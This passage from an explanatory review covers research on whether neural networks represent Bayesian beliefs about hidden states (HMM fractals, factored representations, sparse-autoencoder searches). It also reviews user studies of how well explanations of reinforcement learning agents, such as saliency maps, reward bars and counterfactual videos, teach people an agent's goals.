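After the HMM above emits A twice, the formula gives A a score of 0.33 + 0.44 + 0.52 = 1.29, which can't be a probability. The exact belief is 0.975. The corrections overshoot because each one is calculated without the other letter. The MLP, a later part of the network, then has to convert the result into a valid belief.

In one-layer transformers trained on similar HMMs, the activations after the attention step formed a different fractal, which the formula had predicted. After the MLP, they formed the fractal of exact beliefs. The theory also predicted how much attention each earlier letter would receive.

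It also predicted when a network with a single attention unit, or head, would fail. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. When x is above 1/3, this factor is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternation. Networks with one head did perform worse on such HMMs, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

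This is better evidence than decoding alone because it describes how the network computes the belief, but it covers only very small networks and one family of HMMs. The formula matched closely when each state emitted its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The match was weaker further outside that range, and the HMM above uses 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues also did not work out exactly how the MLP does its part of the computation.

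### Several hidden variables at once

Real data depends on many hidden variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. For five independent variables with three states each, a belief about every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while a separate belief about each variable takes only 5 × 2 = 10. A factored MDP achieves the same reduction by using named variables.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes of this size. Each combination of their outputs appeared as one of 432 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the data showed that there were five parts. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Larger networks, which had room for all 242 numbers, gave similar results.

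The team then replaced some symbols at random, which made the five beliefs depend on one another, so representing them separately lost information. The networks still learned roughly ten dimensions first, and added more later if there was enough noise to make it worthwhile.

These results are encouraging for explaining the networks, because a person could examine one variable at a time. But the belief about each variable corresponded exactly to a prediction about the next symbol, so this experiment can't show that the networks stored anything beyond those predictions.

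### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Nobody can write down an HMM for English, but researchers can add one hidden variable to otherwise normal text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) did this by generating text with a language model and shifting the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions at each token (a word or word fragment). The direction followed a Markov chain arranged as a ring. It stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours.

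He then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text. He calculated the ideal beliefs from the writer's token probabilities, which the new network never received. The table includes a control network whose training text used the same eight directions but switched between them in any order. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average.

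| Source of the belief | R² against the ideal belief | Correct guesses of the active direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |
| Network trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Control trained without the ring | 0.41 | 52% |

Guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so the network clearly tracked the variable. But most of this success didn't require knowledge of the Markov chain, because a direction lasts 20 tokens on average, long enough to infer it from the text alone. The gap of 0.08 between the two R² values is the evidence that the network learned the chain. There was no gap before the first change of direction, when knowing the ring can't help.

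Jerpelea also tested whether the network arranged the eight directions in a ring. A first plot showed a clear circle, but he recognised that this could be an artefact, because the activations just after a change may still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. When he used only the text before the first change, the circle vanished from the plot. A more sensitive test found a weaker circle, which explained 38% of the variation between the directions. Of the 2,520 possible ring orders, the true one fitted best, whereas in the controls it ranked around the middle.

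### Searching a language model without knowing the states

Researchers don't know which hidden variables to look for in an existing language model. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for activations that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features, chosen here from 16,384. He grouped related features, fitted a shape to each group and selected 13 promising groups. Only three of the random groups he made for comparison passed the same screening.

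A triangle doesn't necessarily represent a belief, since three unrelated features could each cover one corner. He therefore tested whether a position in the shape predicted the model's next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the random groups did. The test favours the shape, because it has at least two free coordinates and is compared with only one feature. Passing shows that the combination contains useful information, but doesn't establish that its coordinates are probabilities.

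He also pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's label. Only eight groups had labels clear enough for this test. The random groups scored up to 0.358, about as high as most of the real ones.

One group passed the predictive test and had the highest steering score, 0.419. The corners of its triangle seem to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. But the judge rarely recognised the second-person corner, even in unsteered text. Inside the triangle, where a belief would be most uncertain, the position predicted the next token worse than the best single feature did. The group may therefore switch between grammatical persons rather than represent a probability for each. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and notes that no labelled data sets could settle the question.

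The match with theory gets weaker as the data gets closer to ordinary language. Large models may still have beliefs that are hard to detect, since a planted variable has only a small effect on each token, and a search without known states may look in the wrong place. But the near-perfect fractal from a three-state HMM is not a good guide to what an engineer would find in a commercial language model.

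### Why a readable belief may not be the reason

Suppose a recurrent network repairs the factory's machine every tenth step. Because of an earlier stage of training, its memory also contains the recent gauge readings. A researcher could decode an accurate probability of wear from this memory and wrongly report that the network repairs the machine because it is probably worn, when the step count alone triggers the repair.

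A network can also predict accurately without updating any belief. In the three-state HMM, an ideal observer who has just received three As gives A a probability of 0.988 if those are the first letters, and 0.977 if the state was certainly B just before them. Because the earlier history makes so little difference, a network that looked up the last few letters in a memorised table would be almost right here, and a fitted map could still decode nearly correct beliefs from it.

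Failing to decode a belief is equally inconclusive. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the process with two random bits perfectly, even though no affine map can recover the beliefs. They also acknowledge that their experiment didn't test whether the trained networks update beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The discrete states that Koul's method inserts into a network determine its actions, but nobody knows what those states mean. A decoded belief has a clear meaning, but it may not affect the network's output.

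To close the second gap, researchers have to change the belief and check how the network responds. In the earlier example with a noisy gauge, the factory should repair the machine once the probability of wear exceeds 0.51. If a network controls the repairs, a researcher could change the decoded probability from 0.40 to 0.64 and leave the rest of the network's memory unchanged. A network that acts on this belief should switch from running the machine to repairing it. If the researcher makes the network run the machine anyway, its next belief should follow from 0.64 and the new gauge reading, not from 0.40.

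## What people learn from the explanations

An explanation can describe a decision correctly without teaching the reader anything. To find out whether readers have learned something, researchers need to ask them questions with known answers, and few do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

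### How researchers measure understanding

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend testing what people can do with an explanation as well as asking what they think of it. Every common measure misses something:

| Measure | What people have to do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do next | Whether they know why, or just guessed |
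| Goal | Pick the agent's aim from a list | Whether they can predict single actions |
| Altered state | Find a change that would make the agent act differently | Whether they know what the agent is trying to achieve |
| Choice of agent | Pick the better agent for a task | Whether a wrong choice comes from misunderstanding the agent or the task |
| Self-report | Rate their own understanding, confidence or trust | Whether they are right |

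Someone can predict actions perfectly without knowing the reasons for them. An operator who has memorised "run when good, repair when worn" would predict every action of the three-state machine's policy. But that policy is the best one for any replacement cost above 12.91, so the operator may not know what a replacement costs. If that cost fell to 10 in the model, the operator would wrongly predict a repair. Another operator who knew every price but not how often worn machines break could not predict whether the factory will repair one.

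Some tests also don't work with some explanations. Asking people to predict the next action is pointless if the explanation has already told them what it is. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) avoids this by explaining a team's failure on one map and asking people for a prediction on another.

Self-reports are easy to collect, but *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgement can reward explanations for being persuasive. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect self-reports alongside the other measures, because an explanation that makes people confident and wrong may be worse than none. They also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action, to show how well people do without help.

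### Guessing the goals of four game-playing agents

Towers and colleagues trained four neural networks to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point per dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for each time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for each time step alive.

They recruited 100 people online in North America and the UK. Each person saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals that agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. The middle columns of the table follow from the published counts, and "confident" includes "very confident":

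| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers, people who only guessed would usually get between about 21% and 29% right, so the results for saliency maps and next-action descriptions are consistent with people learning nothing about the goal.

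Much of the forecast's score comes from one agent, which was trying to lose a life. People identified that agent's goal 50.5% of the time, but were close to chance on the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With the videos, people scored above chance for every goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts.

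Among people shown saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network relies on. A highlighted ghost, for example, could mean the agent is chasing it, avoiding it or trying to get caught.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, and 76% of those answers were wrong. For next-action descriptions, the 48 "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. Confidence was more informative for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. (Only five answers were "very unconfident".)

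People's ratings of their understanding also didn't match how accurately they answered. They rated the next-action description almost as highly as the videos, although it led to about half as many correct answers. They rated the forecast lowest, although their answers with it were the second most accurate.

The study has some weaknesses, most of which Towers and colleagues acknowledge. Each person answered only four questions about each kind of explanation, the survey had no attention checks, and some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which would make those goals harder to recognise.

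### Reward bars and saliency maps

Reward bars chart an agent's action values, split by type of reward. In 2019, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues compared them with saliency maps in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They showed 124 people with no AI training 14 decisions an agent made in a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

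Afterwards, all participants described how the agent worked. Only the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the group that saw none (p = 0.005). Taken together, participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than the rest (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

The bars also showed an error in the agent's predictions. Even when it was attacking an enemy, the agent predicted that it would lose points for damaging its own side. It had learned these predictions while still trying random actions, which sometimes included attacks on its own side, and it no longer made such attacks if it had a choice. Only eight people noticed the error, and all of them had seen reward bars.

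The explanations gave no consistent advantage in predicting the agent's actions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with no explanation predicted best. At one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, which people could guess without help. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and got it wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. If the study had measured only predictions, the combined explanation would have looked useless or even harmful.

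### Choosing which moments to show

Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so someone has to choose which decisions to explain. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, picks the moments in recorded play when the choice of action matters most. The original version scores each state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

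For the three-state machine, the gap is 12.71 when the machine is good and 12.19 when it is worn, so a summary would probably show both states. If worn machines break with probability 0.12 instead of 0.5, the gap for a worn machine falls to 0.22. A short summary might then leave out repairs, although they are half of the policy.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars together. In one study, 127 people judged the priorities of simulated drivers, such as whether an agent gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. In another, 159 people judged those of agents playing Ms. Pacman. Participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars.

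Reward bars improved accuracy in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pacman, and even there it made no significant overall difference for people who had the bars. It may matter more when priorities are close. For one driver, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rates were:

| | Random states | HIGHLIGHTS states |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | 18% | 26% |
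| With reward bars | 44% | 55% |

These figures have wide margins of error. Septon and colleagues also concede that reward bars may have suited the task too well, since people were asked which reward the agent preferred and the bars nearly show the answer. For Ms. Pacman, the researchers had worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars show. The agents learned each type of reward separately, using the hybrid method described earlier, so the bars didn't necessarily describe a future that could happen. People could therefore answer correctly even when the bars were wrong about the rewards the agent could expect.

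### Showing what could have been different

Reward bars show what an agent expects, but not what its actions lead to. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos of a simulated driver that show its actual path next to an alternative. In the alternative, the agent takes its second-best action once and then follows its usual policy for a few steps. The table gives the share of questions about the agents' priorities that people answered correctly:

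| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of alternatives | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. People in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study did not have this problem. Yet 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last of the three and 28 ranked the videos first, so a designer who relied on these preferences would have dropped the most effective explanation.

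Another approach is to alter the situation. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained a network to change a game screen as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, if removing a ghost makes Pacman take the shortest route to a pill, the agent was probably avoiding the ghost.

In one study, 81 people judged which object mattered most to each of three agents. Their average score was 0.8 out of 3 without altered images, 1.18 with altered images from an older method and 1.65 with those from a new one. But neither kind of image helped people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer, which also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts even if it survives for less time, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

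Two details weaken the positive result. In computer tests on these agents, the new images led to the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, so many were false as explanations. The researchers also excluded seven of the 30 people given the new images, for reasons such as never looking at them or answering carelessly, but excluded nobody from the group without images. The people who remained in the image group may therefore have been more attentive than those in the other group.

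### Following a tree without understanding it

A test can fail to measure understanding at all. For example, in *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) turn networks that play Ms. Pacman into decision trees. They gave 50 people one of these trees and asked them to work out which action it gives in four situations.

The tree tests 16 unnamed numbers that a network extracted from the screen, so a participant could get every answer right without knowing that the numbers came from a game. The task measures whether people can follow a flowchart. Following one helps them check a decision but doesn't show that they know the reason for it.

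The study had no comparison group, and the paper presents the results only as charts. The printed questions also don't match the printed tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the tree tests feature 13 first. The study therefore can't support Qian and colleagues' conclusion that their method preserves human comprehension. They acknowledge that the features lack meaning and that they tested only one game and one tree.

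### Do rewards and future events teach people more than highlighted inputs?

The results so far seem to favour explanations based on rewards and future events. Saliency maps did worst in the goal study, and reward bars helped in several others. In Huber and colleagues' comparison across studies, people scored 37% of the maximum with saliency maps, 50% with altered images and 60% with reward bars, although the tasks differed.

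But most of these studies asked about goals or priorities, which gives explanations based on rewards an advantage. Explanations based on the input might work better for questions about what an agent can see. In an earlier study that Huber and colleagues describe, altered images helped people identify a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see one of the objects in the game. Reward bars might not have revealed that problem. Even in the strategy game, everyone who saw only reward bars mispredicted one decision that depended on the agent's own health.

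The explanations also differed in form as well as content. The most successful explanation in the goal study was a video, and the least successful was a still image. The video didn't mention rewards, and people may have learned just from watching the agent play. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) points out that a designer can convey the same rewards as a list of weights or through demonstrations. To find out which content works best, researchers would have to keep the form the same.

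The participants and agents also limit the conclusions. Most participants were lay people who had a few minutes to learn what the charts meant, and an engineer might have learned much more from a reward forecast. Nearly all the agents were neural networks in games or simple simulations. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, researchers had so far applied counterfactual explanations only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games, even though people find them intuitive.

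*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) comes closer to testing an explicit Markov model. Its 39 participants watched demonstrations by two robots, each following the optimal policy of a small grid-world MDP, and then predicted the robots' paths in new situations. During training, some only made predictions, while others also had to explain their reasoning or correct a wrong path.

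The teaching method made no significant difference, either immediately or when 30 of the participants returned about a day later. Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting improved people's memory of the policy, but the differences in how their scores changed could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.59 for correct paths and 0.23 for the severity of their mistakes).

Of the 25 participants who had to give explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs instead of copying the examples or restating the task. These 15 tended to predict better than most of the others. This suggests that lay people naturally think about an agent in terms of rewards, but the study didn't test whether showing people the rewards would improve their predictions.

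### The comparison that is missing

Nobody appears to have tested whether people understand an explicit Markov model better than a deep network that does the same job. The studies of explicit models described earlier compared a model's explanations with other explanations of the same model, with explanations from a human adviser, or with no explanation. Some, including the MeanRESP studies, measured only preferences and self-reports.

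A fair test would need an MDP and a network that make the same decisions, so that any difference in people's answers came from the explanations. For the factory, researchers could train a network to imitate the MDP's repair policy. One group would see the MDP's expected breakdowns and costs, another would see the best available explanation of the network, and a third would see only the decisions. The explanations should be similar in form and length, and participants should include engineers and lay people.

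Asking people to predict the next repair would be too easy a test, because they can learn the pattern by watching. Researchers should also ask them what the system would do if a replacement cost 10, and check whether they can find an error planted in its breakdown probability. These tasks test the main advantage claimed for Markov models, that people can inspect and correct them.

A fourth group could see reward bars from a network trained to estimate each type of reward. If this group did as well as the people who saw the MDP, the benefit would come from splitting up the rewards, and writing down the probabilities would have added little to people's understanding.
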